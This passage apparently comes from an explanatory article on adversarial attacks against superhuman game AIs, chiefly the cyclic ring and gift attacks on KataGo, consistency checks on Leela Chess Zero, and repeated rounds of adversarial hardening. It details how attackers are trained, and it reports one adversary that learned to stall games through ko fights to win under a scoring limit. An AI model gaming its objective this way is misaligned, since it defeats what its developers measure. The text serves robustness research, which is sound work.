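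But KataGo was using only one visit per move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64. At 256 and 512 visits, Pelrine could still reach suitable positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The weakness remained, since the trained adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits. Pelrine's team suspects that the attacker must also balance the value of moves across the whole board, which is hard for a person to judge. KataGo would have to rate no other move much higher than offering the stones, but not examine the consequences closely.

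The second attack was also difficult. Many of Pelrine's attempts failed only at the end, when KataGo responded to the threat and saved its ring. The successful game depended on a distraction at move 277, when Pelrine threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which lost it many points but left it well ahead as long as the ring survived. It then had one last chance to save the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but played elsewhere. Pelrine suggests that the final threat works best when it looks like an ordinary, valuable capture.

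The bigger ring was much easier to use. Pelrine aimed for a large ring with an eye and gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to search further ahead to find the capture. Pelrine won on the third attempt, with KataGo using eight times as many visits as in the previous win. *Positional adversarial training* takes the small number of attempts as a sign that the attack is easier for people to learn. That is plausible, but by then Pelrine also had weeks more practice against the same network.

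Hardening therefore made human attacks more difficult but did not prevent them. A person's success also depends on which attack they copy. Some of a trained adversary's play follows a plan that a person can carry out, but other parts seem to depend on details of the network's evaluations that people can't see.

### Shin Jinseo's match

Shin Jinseo's 2–1 win in July 2026 was very different from Pelrine's success. Shin is a far stronger player, and he received handicap stones, whereas Pelrine had given them to the program.

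Shin had two extra stones in each game. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the South Korean news agency Yonhap, he had five hours of thinking time, followed by 30-second overtime. KataGo had to play every move within 20 seconds. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

강 reports that Shin lost the first game badly after KataGo played an unexpected move in the opening. Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after this defeat he thought even one win would be difficult.

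In the second game, Shin tried to protect his head start, which the Yangcheng Evening News puts at about 17 points. He chose the flying dagger opening, a long sequence of established moves that fills a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo gained ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. He made no mistakes in the endgame and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

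Shin played the third game in a similar way. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits a strategy of avoiding fights and taking territory. 观察者网 reports that Shin began the game with an estimated lead of 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning. From move 80 he attacked along the top of the board, built a large area reaching into the centre, and turned it into territory. He won by 11.5 points.

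These margins are smaller than the head start, so KataGo gained ground in both of the games it lost, by roughly 12 points in the second game and six or seven in the third. Shin may have given up some of these points deliberately, since a player who is ahead can do so to keep the position simple.

The handicap is therefore essential to understanding the result, but some headlines leave it out. 서울신문's headline calls the match a human triumph over a "god" of AI Go. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also reports that Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo on 21 July. This is wrong, because Pelrine had beaten KataGo years earlier without a handicap, and Shin had already won the second game on 19 July. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official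 game, though with a two-stone handicap.

Shin's result was still impressive. The South Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by 观察者网, reported that KataGo had won overwhelmingly in earlier two-stone games against professionals. Few people in the Go world expected Shin to win the match. But three games are a small sample. A player with a one-in-three chance of winning each game would win a best-of-three match about 26% of the time.

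KataGo may also be less suited to giving handicaps than to playing even games. In self-play, a program trains against replies about as good as its own, and its search, unlike the adversary's, assumes replies of that strength. The search will therefore undervalue complicated positions that a person would misjudge, though such a position may be the program's best practical chance when it is behind. Developers can adjust a program to take more risks in handicap games, so this limitation need not be permanent.

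Shin and Pelrine also relied on opposite assumptions about KataGo's judgement. 羊城晚报 explains that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents generally assume it has already worked out an answer. They therefore do best to avoid fighting. This is sensible in ordinary positions, where KataGo usually has an answer. But in a cyclic attack, KataGo leaves its ring undefended because it has misjudged the position, and a player who trusted its judgement would miss the chance to capture the ring.

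### Is a program that loses this way superhuman?

People have argued in online forums about whether a program that loses to an amateur deserves to be called superhuman. The question is reasonable, because it seems odd to call a program superhuman at Go if it misses a danger that a novice could learn to recognise. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the cyclic attack.

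The usual defense of calling these programs "superhuman" is that the word describes results in ordinary play. On Wang and colleagues' rating scale, the 2022 KataGo network using 512 visits was about 655 points above the best human. Under the Elo formula, that human would have an expected score of about 2% in an even game. Shin's match does not contradict this estimate, since he needed a two-stone handicap and much more time to compete. Pelrine also did not reach KataGo's level by becoming better at Go in general.

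This defence is convincing if "superhuman" describes average results against ordinary opponents. Tseng and colleagues define a separate standard, human robustness, under which nobody should be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo meets the first standard, with a rating far above any person's, but fails the second. The disagreement largely disappears once people say which standard they mean.

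A high rating doesn't rule out gaps in a program's understanding of the game. If KataGo had a correct general method for judging whether groups are alive, it should be able to apply it to a group that forms a ring. Its failure to do so suggests that it learned a method that works in the positions that usually arise but not in others.

### What open play can reveal

KataGo has been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practise and analyse their games with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody used the pass attack or the cyclic attack before their adversaries did. Years of public use therefore did not expose a weakness that an amateur later exploited to win 14 of 15 games.

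One likely reason is that people rarely play in the way the attack requires. Someone who accidentally fell as far behind as the attacker does would probably resign. People also use KataGo mainly to learn good moves, so they have little reason to keep trying bad ones.

Open play became much more useful for finding weaknesses once people knew about the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues report that online players found new arrangements of cyclic positions, which KataGo's developers then added to its training. Human players seem good at exploring variations of a known weakness, even if they are unlikely to be the first to find it.

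In August 2026 Ke Jie, the Chinese professional who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, spoke about beating Go AI by playing absurdly. The experiments support only a narrower claim. Random moves nearly always lose to KataGo once it searches even a little, and the absurd-looking opening moves of the cyclic attack help only because they prepare a particular capture. Shin, by contrast, succeeded by playing solid moves to protect a lead.

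Outside Go, two recent self-play systems are known mainly for their results against ordinary opponents. Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces. It won 15 games against a champion, drew four and lost one. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. The other system plays Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map, and came first in ten weekly rankings.

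These results are good evidence of playing strength, but neither tests the system against an opponent trained to beat it. The champion's single win does not show whether Ataraxos has a repeatedly exploitable weakness. In a game with hidden pieces, a program can also reveal information through predictable patterns of play, and 20 games may be too few for an opponent to notice them. A program can beat professionals and still be highly exploitable, as Polaris was in poker.

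The Generals.io rankings are more informative in one respect, because a public ladder gives many opponents repeated chances to find a weakness. If there were an easy way to beat the agent, someone would probably have found it. But KataGo had faced far more human scrutiny before researchers exposed its weakness by training an adversary against it. Learning whether either system has a similar weakness would require training an attacker against it. Even if that attacker failed, it would have tried strategies that people playing to win would never consider.

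## Testing the programs' own judgements

Matches and trained attackers expose a mistake only when it makes the program lose a game. Researchers can also test a program's judgements directly, by having it evaluate two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one is wrong, and researchers don't need to know which. This makes the test useful for superhuman programs, whose individual judgements people cannot reliably check.

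### Consistency checks in chess

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Leela gives each position a value *q* between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), from the viewpoint of the player to move. They checked four rules:

1. If a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the expected result. The value after the move should be the negative of the value before it, because it is now the other player's turn.
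2. The same should hold when the program plays the move it recommends.
3. If White and Black swap positions, each side should inherit the other's chances.
4. If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.

The researchers tested the first three rules on 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games. For the fourth, they generated 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, and recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. The table shows how often the two values differed by more than a given amount.

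| Change to the position | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win. Differences this large are rare, but they still occurred in about 120 of the 400,000 positions (0.03%). Rotated boards probably gave the worst results partly because the test kept the largest of seven differences and because positions without pawns seldom occur in real games.

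In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to the square e8. Once Black had made that move, Leela put Black's chance at 0%, because the move is a blunder that gives White an opportunity to checkmate. Leela calculates the chance of winning from *q* and its estimate *d* of the chance of a draw:

$$p(\text{win})=\frac{q+1-d}{2}$$

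If the chance of a draw is negligible both times, *q* fell from 0.36 to −1, a drop of 1.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. A position is worth as much as the best move available in it, so Leela's favourable evaluation of Black's position and its choice of the rook move as best cannot both be right. The 68% might have been accurate if Black had played a different move.

The four rules test slightly different things. After a recommended move, the search starts one move further into the game and can reach threats that were previously too deep to find, so a change in the evaluation may reflect new information. Rotating the board adds no information, so a large difference between the evaluations of the original and rotated boards is a clear contradiction.

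More search made Leela more consistent. With the network alone, 11.2% of recommended moves changed the value by more than 0.25. This fell to 0.2% with 400 positions searched and 0.03% with 3,200. Between 100 and 3,200 positions, each doubling of the search removed on average about a quarter of the differences above 0.05 and two fifths of those above 0.1. At that rate, further search would keep reducing the contradictions without eliminating them.

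Large contradictions in a program's judgements are also easier to find with a deliberate search. Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the positions that produce the largest contradictions. With 1,600 positions searched per evaluation, differences above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random boards and in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards in three runs of the algorithm. An average over ordinary positions therefore understates what an opponent could find, just as poker matches understated how exploitable the programs were.

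It is less clear whether a stronger network helps, because the experiments used only one Leela network. The nearest comparison comes from Stockfish, which can evaluate positions with either a neural network or older rules written by experts. Matching Leela's strength took a search of 81,000 positions with the neural network and 4.1 million with the older rules. The older version was more consistent, with differences above 0.5 for 0.2% of recommended moves, compared with 1.1% for the neural version.

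When the researchers cut the older version's search to 81,000 positions, its figure rose to 1.2%, so its advantage had come from searching more. With equal search, the neural network was much more consistent on rotated boards, where 1.8% of positions had differences above 0.5, compared with 6.9% for the older version. Better evaluation therefore seems to help with some contradictions, while more search helps with all of them.

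Fluri and colleagues also examined whether fixing one inconsistency in the forecasts of the language model GPT-4 would fix others. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. When they instructed GPT-4 to consider both questions together, large violations of this rule fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But large differences between its forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. There was no sign that the improvement carried over, though the increase may be due to chance, since the rewording test had only 104 questions.

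### Adding meaningless stones in Go

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for Go positions in which adding one or two irrelevant stones changes a program's judgement. In one example, KataGo correctly chooses a move that kills a large white group. After the researchers add two stones at distant edges of the board, KataGo with 50 visits instead saves four of its own stones and lets the white group live, a mistake that amateurs can recognise.

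The researchers needed a definition of "irrelevant" that a computer could check. They used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner and counted a stone as irrelevant if it lay inside one side's territory and adding it changed the examiner's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. To keep the examiner from being misled too, they made it consider the best move from the original position.

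The attack succeeded if it made the program's estimated chance of winning wrong by at least 50 points, or if it made the program switch from a good move to one at least 50 points worse. For a switch to count, the first move had to be good and the second bad on both the original and the altered board.

The table gives KataGo's results on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, had played against itself.

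| KataGo's visits | Games with a badly wrong estimate | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These rates are the share of games with at least one failure. Each game had around 600,000 altered positions on average, and at 50 visits the search for a losing move tried about 90,000 of them per game, so individual failures may be very rare. The success rate was already falling when the tests stopped at 50 visits, slightly below Tseng and colleagues' threshold for superhuman play.

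Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases. They recognised every losing move by programs without search, but only 70% of those by programs with search, whose mistakes were subtler.

Stronger programs' moves held up better under the attack, but their evaluations did not. Without search, KataGo's moves were harder to disrupt than those of the weaker Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Yet in 86% of games, a single stone could shift KataGo's estimated chance of winning by at least 70 percentage points, compared with 70% of games for Leela Zero and 65% for ELF OpenGo.

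Many failures came from the order of moves. The networks' input includes the most recent moves, and Lan and colleagues found that the networks rely too heavily on the last one. In the example above, KataGo's network finds the right move if its input lists a relevant white stone as the last move, even though the board is the same. Averaging the network's output over two move orders reduced the success of one-stone attacks on its moves from 84% of games to 58%.

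Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. It is the program's turn both before and after the alteration, so one of the two inserted moves is always its own. The history therefore shows the program wasting a turn, which it would not have done in a real game. An attacker who could choose the program's moves would also have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

The objection is convincing if the aim is to beat KataGo, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no way to steer a game into these positions. But they also wanted to test how well a program's understanding generalises, and a strong human can play sensibly from any legal position. The failures count by that standard, although the ones caused by the move order may reflect how the network processes its input more than its understanding of the board.

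Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of move histories by testing complete play from a hand-made position. Black has several disconnected columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any other pair. Once all the columns are connected, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is following the rule for many moves without a single error.

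### Failure scenarios in simulated football

Football has no obvious pairs of equivalent positions, so Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, compared a program with weaker ones in the same situation. Their method, MADRID, searches for starting positions in which a weaker program would do better. They applied it to TiZero, then the leading program for simulated 11-a-side football. TiZero's developers had trained it for 45 days with self-play and a series of prepared exercises.

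The measure is an estimate of regret, meaning how much better another policy would have done from the same start:

$$\text{regret}=V(\text{reference},\text{TiZero})-V(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero})$$

*V* is the first-named team's average result over four runs, where a run counts as +1 if that team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither team scores. The reference is one of 48 earlier versions of TiZero or one of three simple programs built into the game. A positive regret means the reference did better against TiZero than TiZero did against itself.

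MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and assigns each starting position to the cell containing the ball. For each cell and each reference, it keeps the starting position with the highest regret so far. It then repeatedly picks one of these positions, moves the players and ball slightly at random, and keeps the new version if its regret is higher. This produces a map of weaknesses across the whole pitch instead of a single way to win.

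TiZero was stronger than the references from random starting positions, but the references scored against it about 70% of the time from the positions that MADRID found. They did so within the first 128 steps of a match that normally lasts 3,000. The simulator is partly random, and the method keeps the best results from only four runs, so some of these positions may have high regret because of luck.

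However, the recordings show TiZero making recognisable mistakes. It often passes to teammates who are clearly offside, shoots from narrow angles when it could move closer to the centre, and sometimes shoots into its own goal. Its players always sprint and try to block opponents without tackling them, so a slow-moving opponent can walk past three defenders and score.

As in the Go experiment, the researchers chose where the players started, so most of these situations might rarely arise in a match. The weakness against slow runners looks more useful to an opponent, who can move slowly in any game. Samvelyan and colleagues tested it only from prepared positions, so it is not known how much it would help an opponent over a full match.

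### How KataGo misjudges rings

The ring in the cyclic attack is different because the adversary reaches it through ordinary play and then wins more than 95% of its games against a superhuman KataGo. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring. If these estimates were accurate, KataGo would lose fewer than one in 100 such games.

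The researchers scored the programs' estimates of who would win with a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a program gives the correct result a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*. Giving the eventual winner a 50% chance results in a penalty of 0.69, and giving it a 1% chance results in 4.6. In games that KataGo lost to the adversary, its penalty stayed well above the level in its self-play games until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

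In some games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning swung back and forth before settling. During one ko fight, between moves 248 and 272, it changed sharply several times, while the adversary's estimates changed slowly and were less confident. Each sudden swing is the kind of contradiction Fluri and colleagues looked for, because the position had not changed enough to justify both values.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of nearly identical boards. In one pair, they changed the colour of a single stone so that a ring was no longer closed. The change did not affect who was ahead, the best next move, any group's liberties or which groups were alive. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two boards very differently, which is strong evidence that the ring shape itself causes the error.

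They then looked inside the network, which processes the board in about 40 layers. Each layer has 256 channels, each a grid with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. Layer 25 showed no comparable difference. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions.

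Further comparisons supported this finding. The difference appeared in a hand-made position and in positions from or based on real games. It was weaker when the ring was safe anyway, and it disappeared when the researchers moved a stone near a ring that was already broken. They did not test whether changing the channels improved KataGo's judgement. The trained and original networks had also begun to diverge before layer 26, especially from about layer 21, so the channels may carry an error that starts earlier.

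### The local-rule hypothesis

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offers a possible explanation in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. He suggests that judging large rings correctly requires a more complex method than judging ordinary groups, and that this method is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are very common, and a few layers can recognise them. Large rings that are not already safe for other reasons probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the harder method.

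On this account, the network has learned a local rule that decides whether a group is alive by passing information between neighbouring points. Wang and colleagues report Wu's more specific idea that such a rule fails because the network cannot detect when information travelling around a ring has returned to a point it has already counted. The network would therefore count the same liberties several times and treat the group as very safe.

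In a simplified version of the problem, each stone adds its own liberties to a running total and passes the total to the next stone. In a line of stones with five liberties, the total correctly ends at five. In a ring with five liberties, the total is five after one lap, 10 after two and 15 after three, unless something marks where the count began.

KataGo can't be making exactly this mistake, because its input already includes liberty counts computed by ordinary code. Any double counting would have to affect something the network works out for itself, such as whether the group can gain more liberties or form eyes. KataGo also appears to misjudge groups that are one stone short of a full ring, perhaps because it treats stones that could easily connect as already connected.

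Ladders provide some indirect support. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on stones on the far side. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs often misjudge ladders even with thousands of visits, although beginners learn them early. KataGo avoids the problem with separate code that reads ladders and passes the result to the network. Judging either a ring or a ladder requires combining information over long distances, which a local rule would do badly.

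A narrower version of the hypothesis is that the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from nearby points. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a transformer, in which every part of the board can draw directly on every other. It also loses to ring attacks, and it misjudges rings even on 11 × 11 boards, which have about a third as many points as a full board. Long distances are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for that network. But a transformer can learn a local rule if the rule works in nearly all of its training games, so the result does not refute Wu's broader idea.

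Researchers could test this more directly by training a simple model, called a probe, to read the network's estimate of a group's safety from its internal activity in ordinary positions, and then applying it to rings. If Wu is right, the estimate should be accurate for a broken ring. For a closed ring it should be too high, and should keep rising in later layers as information goes around the ring again. Researchers could also copy the values of the suspect channels at layer 26 from the broken-ring board to the closed-ring board. If this corrected KataGo's evaluation without disturbing its evaluation of other positions, those channels would be part of the cause and not just a symptom.

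Other work on Go networks shows that such tests are practical. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) used probes on two networks and found simple stone patterns in the early layers, while concepts from human commentary were easiest to read from the later ones. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) measured how much particular combinations of stones contributed to a network's evaluation. Professional players recognised some of the patterns but could not explain others, such as one combination of three stones that favoured White and an overlapping one that favoured Black. No published study seems to have applied either method to rings, so the local-rule hypothesis remains plausible but unconfirmed.

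### Which inconsistencies have cost a game

The misjudgement of rings is the only one of these failures known to have given opponents a reliable way to win complete games. KataGo helps build the ring, and its search often detects the danger too late to prevent a capture that decides the game.

The chess contradictions lack at least one of these features. The position with the rook blunder came from a real game, but nobody has shown how to steer Leela into such positions regularly. More search also removes most of the large contradictions.

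Consistency checks can also miss a weakness that loses games. Because KataGo averages over rotated and reflected boards, it would give a ring and its mirror image nearly the same evaluation, and both would be wrong. The error showed up only when researchers compared a closed ring with a broken one, and they knew to make that comparison because an adversary had already won using a closed ring.

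## Attempts to harden KataGo

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in its public training run to correct its misjudgement of them. Tseng and colleagues later attacked the resulting networks and built two defences of their own. All three defences stopped the original adversary from winning regularly, but new adversaries beat all three. These results are informative mainly because the researchers recorded how much compute each attack took and how much search by the defending program it could overcome.

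### Three standards for a hardened program

Tseng and colleagues judge a defence by three standards. One is human robustness, which means that nobody can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. To define it, they imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The person doesn't have to play better than the program in general, because the observer picks the moments. The better result must be intentional so that lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which happens to block certain attacks, but they lose this protection as they improve.

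Training-compute robustness is the cost of producing a successful attacker:

$$R_p(\pi)=\min_{\alpha}\{\,C(\alpha) : \alpha \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

*C*(α) is the computing power needed to train attacker α, which may use no more computing power per move than the victim π. Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper bound on *R*. For *p* = 0.5, *R* is at most the computing power needed to train the victim, because an exact copy of the victim would win half its games against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore report the computing power used to train an attacker as a percentage of that used to train the victim. A figure near 100% would suggest that attackers can do little better than train an equally good Go player.

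Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the program's results against an attacker improve as the program searches more. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues have the program play a copy of itself limited to a fixed amount of search. If the program needs much more extra search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, it is poor at correcting its own mistakes.

### Starting games from ring positions

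KataGo's developers were already using custom starting positions to teach it situations that self-play rarely covers. About 14% of its self-play games begin from such positions, including some from the flying dagger opening. From December 2022, 0.08% of games began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's play, with KataGo playing both sides as usual. This share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Wu added the arrangements that online players found.

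Adversarial training was a direct response to the coverage gap. It made KataGo play out large rings, which had rarely arisen in self-play, and learn from the results. Several hundred million training steps passed before the original adversary's win rate fell sharply. *Early adversarial training*, a page of results from Wang and colleagues' project, reports that by May 2023 KataGo, playing without search, was winning 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions.

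Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when KataGo used 100,000. It still attacked rings, but had moved them from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

Tseng and colleagues continued with stronger networks from December 2023 and May 2024. The table measures training compute in days on a V100 chip. "Added training" is what each attacker needed beyond the training of the earlier adversary it started from, and the last column includes both.

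| KataGo network | Attacker | Attacker's wins, by KataGo's visits | Added training (V100 days) | Total as a share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before hardening | Original cyclic adversary | 97% at 4,096 | 2,223 | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic adversary | 47% at 4,096 | 1,155 | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | about 1,700 | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring with a double cut inside | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 13% |
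| May 2024 | Bigger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 9% |

The original adversary's share is 10% here, not 14%, because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute than Wang and colleagues do.

### How the gift attack works

For the gift attack, Tseng and colleagues started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, hoping it would explore more widely. At first it mainly learned to stall, using long ko fights to keep games going until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the training program scored the unfinished board. The researchers began counting these games as losses, which cut the share of games that ended this way from 59% to 22%. The stalling stopped after they made the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss.

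The attack that eventually worked uses a sequence Go players call "sending two, returning one." Suppose three points lie in a row beside one of the attacker's dead groups, with a KataGo stone on the middle point and the other two empty. KataGo's stones also surround the far side of the third point.

1. KataGo plays on the first point, for no good reason. Its two stones now have a single liberty, the third point.
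2. The attacker plays on the third point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play on the middle point again, which would capture the attacker's new stone. But this would put the board back exactly as it was before step 1, and the rules forbid that.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The attacker uses its next turn to secure a second eye, and the dead group is alive.

KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even if the rules allowed the recapture, because the board would return to its earlier position. It could have avoided the problem by playing on the third point itself, which would have connected its stones.

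The ban in step 3 depends on the rule set. These games used positional superko, which forbids a player from recreating an earlier arrangement of stones, regardless of whose turn is next. A milder version forbids the repetition only if the same player is to move, and would normally permit this recapture. KataGo can get around the ban by making a serious threat elsewhere. Once the attacker has answered the threat, the board is different and the recapture is legal. The attack therefore works best when KataGo has few such threats.

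*Positional adversarial training* follows one game in which KataGo used 512 visits. By move 24, KataGo put its chance of winning at 98%. The adversary later placed stones inside KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127, where KataGo should eventually have captured them. KataGo first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when capturing them would not have saved anything, and repeated the offer several times. At move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, which meant that accepting another offer there would save its whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344, and the adversary captured at move 345 and secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and the adversary won by 10.5 points.

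This mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network's input marks the moves those rules forbid. KataGo probably makes it because the rules rarely affect which move is best. Similar shapes arise in ordinary games but are usually harmless there, so a network could ignore the rule in this shape and still predict nearly all of its training games correctly.

More search is an effective remedy because the capture and the blocked recapture come within a few moves of the gift. The attacker's win rate drops sharply once KataGo uses more than 1,024 visits. Training on rings probably did not cause the weakness, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this attacker creates. The attacker won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, so it had apparently learned to steer only the newer network into these positions.

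### More rings

Tseng and colleagues trained the other attacker from the December 2023 row over several months, repeatedly replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network. This attacker nearly always built the same shape inside the ring, whereas the original adversary varied its shapes more. They suspect this is because KataGo's training on rings had left fewer arrangements that still worked.

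In February 2024 Wu added positions from the double-cut and gift attacks to KataGo's training, and this repair was faster than the first. By May the double-cut attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the retrained adversary of May 2023 further, this time against the repaired network. After 293 V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo, it was winning most of its games by building large, elongated rings. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped. They had reached 1,024 visits for KataGo, and generating games at higher settings was starting to take a lot of compute.

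The bigger-ring attacker's shorter training does not show that KataGo had become easier to attack. Tseng and colleagues think the double-cut attacker took longer to train because it moved through its training opponents very gradually and had settled on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. The bigger-ring attacker also beat the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits, while the attacker trained against that network had won only 27%. The February repair had therefore dealt with two attacks but left open a better one that already worked against the earlier network.

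### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each repair stops one attack, a developer might keep finding and repairing until no attacks are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this in their second defence, which they call iterated adversarial training. They began with the KataGo network of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary, and repeated two steps:

1. They froze the adversary and trained KataGo. In 18% of the games KataGo played against the adversary, and in the rest it played against itself. They stopped when its win rate against the adversary levelled off.
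2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary against it, starting with very little search for KataGo and adding more as the adversary's win rate rose.

The 18% share of games against the adversary was a compromise between robustness and general strength. In preliminary tests, KataGo often became noticeably weaker when adversary data made up 20% or more of the total, and it was slower to learn to resist the attack when the share was 5% or less. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so the adversary games supplied about 10% of the positions used to train its move choices.

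In this approach, unlike Wu's, KataGo plays directly against an adversary that keeps changing, so nobody has to write ring positions by hand. The share of adversarial games is also far higher. KataGo's general strength fell modestly. With 4,096 visits, the final network rated 107 Elo points below the one it started from, which is still far above any human.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It seldom reached 100%, even though the adversary plays very badly apart from its one exploit. KataGo also remained vulnerable when it used almost no search.

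Given at least 16 visits, each version of KataGo generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries generally beat all the earlier versions of KataGo, so the rounds did not cycle as self-play does in the disc game. KataGo probably kept beating old adversaries because its training data still contained games from every previous round, which provides some of the protection that averaging provides in fictitious play. The adversaries' training data from one round had dropped out by the end of the next, yet their later attacks still worked on older networks.

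All the adversaries attacked rings, but in different ways. In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring and led KataGo to form an eye in the ring itself. In the second round, it built a very large inside group. In the fourth to sixth rounds, it first claimed an area of its own and let KataGo invade, so that KataGo completed the ring by cutting off some of the adversary's stones. In the seventh and eighth rounds, the inside group contained kos. A person who can defend against one of these attacks can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn them one by one.

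Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against the ninth and final version of KataGo. It won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 7,337 V100 days across all stages, or 26% of the victim's total, with 1,005 of those days spent on the last stage.

*Iterated adversarial training*, the project's collection of games from this experiment, includes one at 65,536 visits in which the adversary completed a diamond of four stones in the centre at move 39. KataGo had closed a ring around the diamond by move 80. The adversary finished surrounding the ring at move 193, by which point KataGo could no longer save it, and captured it at move 231.

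This attacker also won 66% of its games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096 against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had not trained against. The same attack worked on two networks that had been hardened in quite different ways, one with Wu's hand-written positions and the other through the nine rounds.

### Fresh attackers against the final version

The ninth adversary built on what its predecessors had learned, which an outside attacker could not have done. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more attackers without using anything from the earlier rounds. One started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings, but it still learned to attack them. After training with only 5% as much computing power as the victim, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

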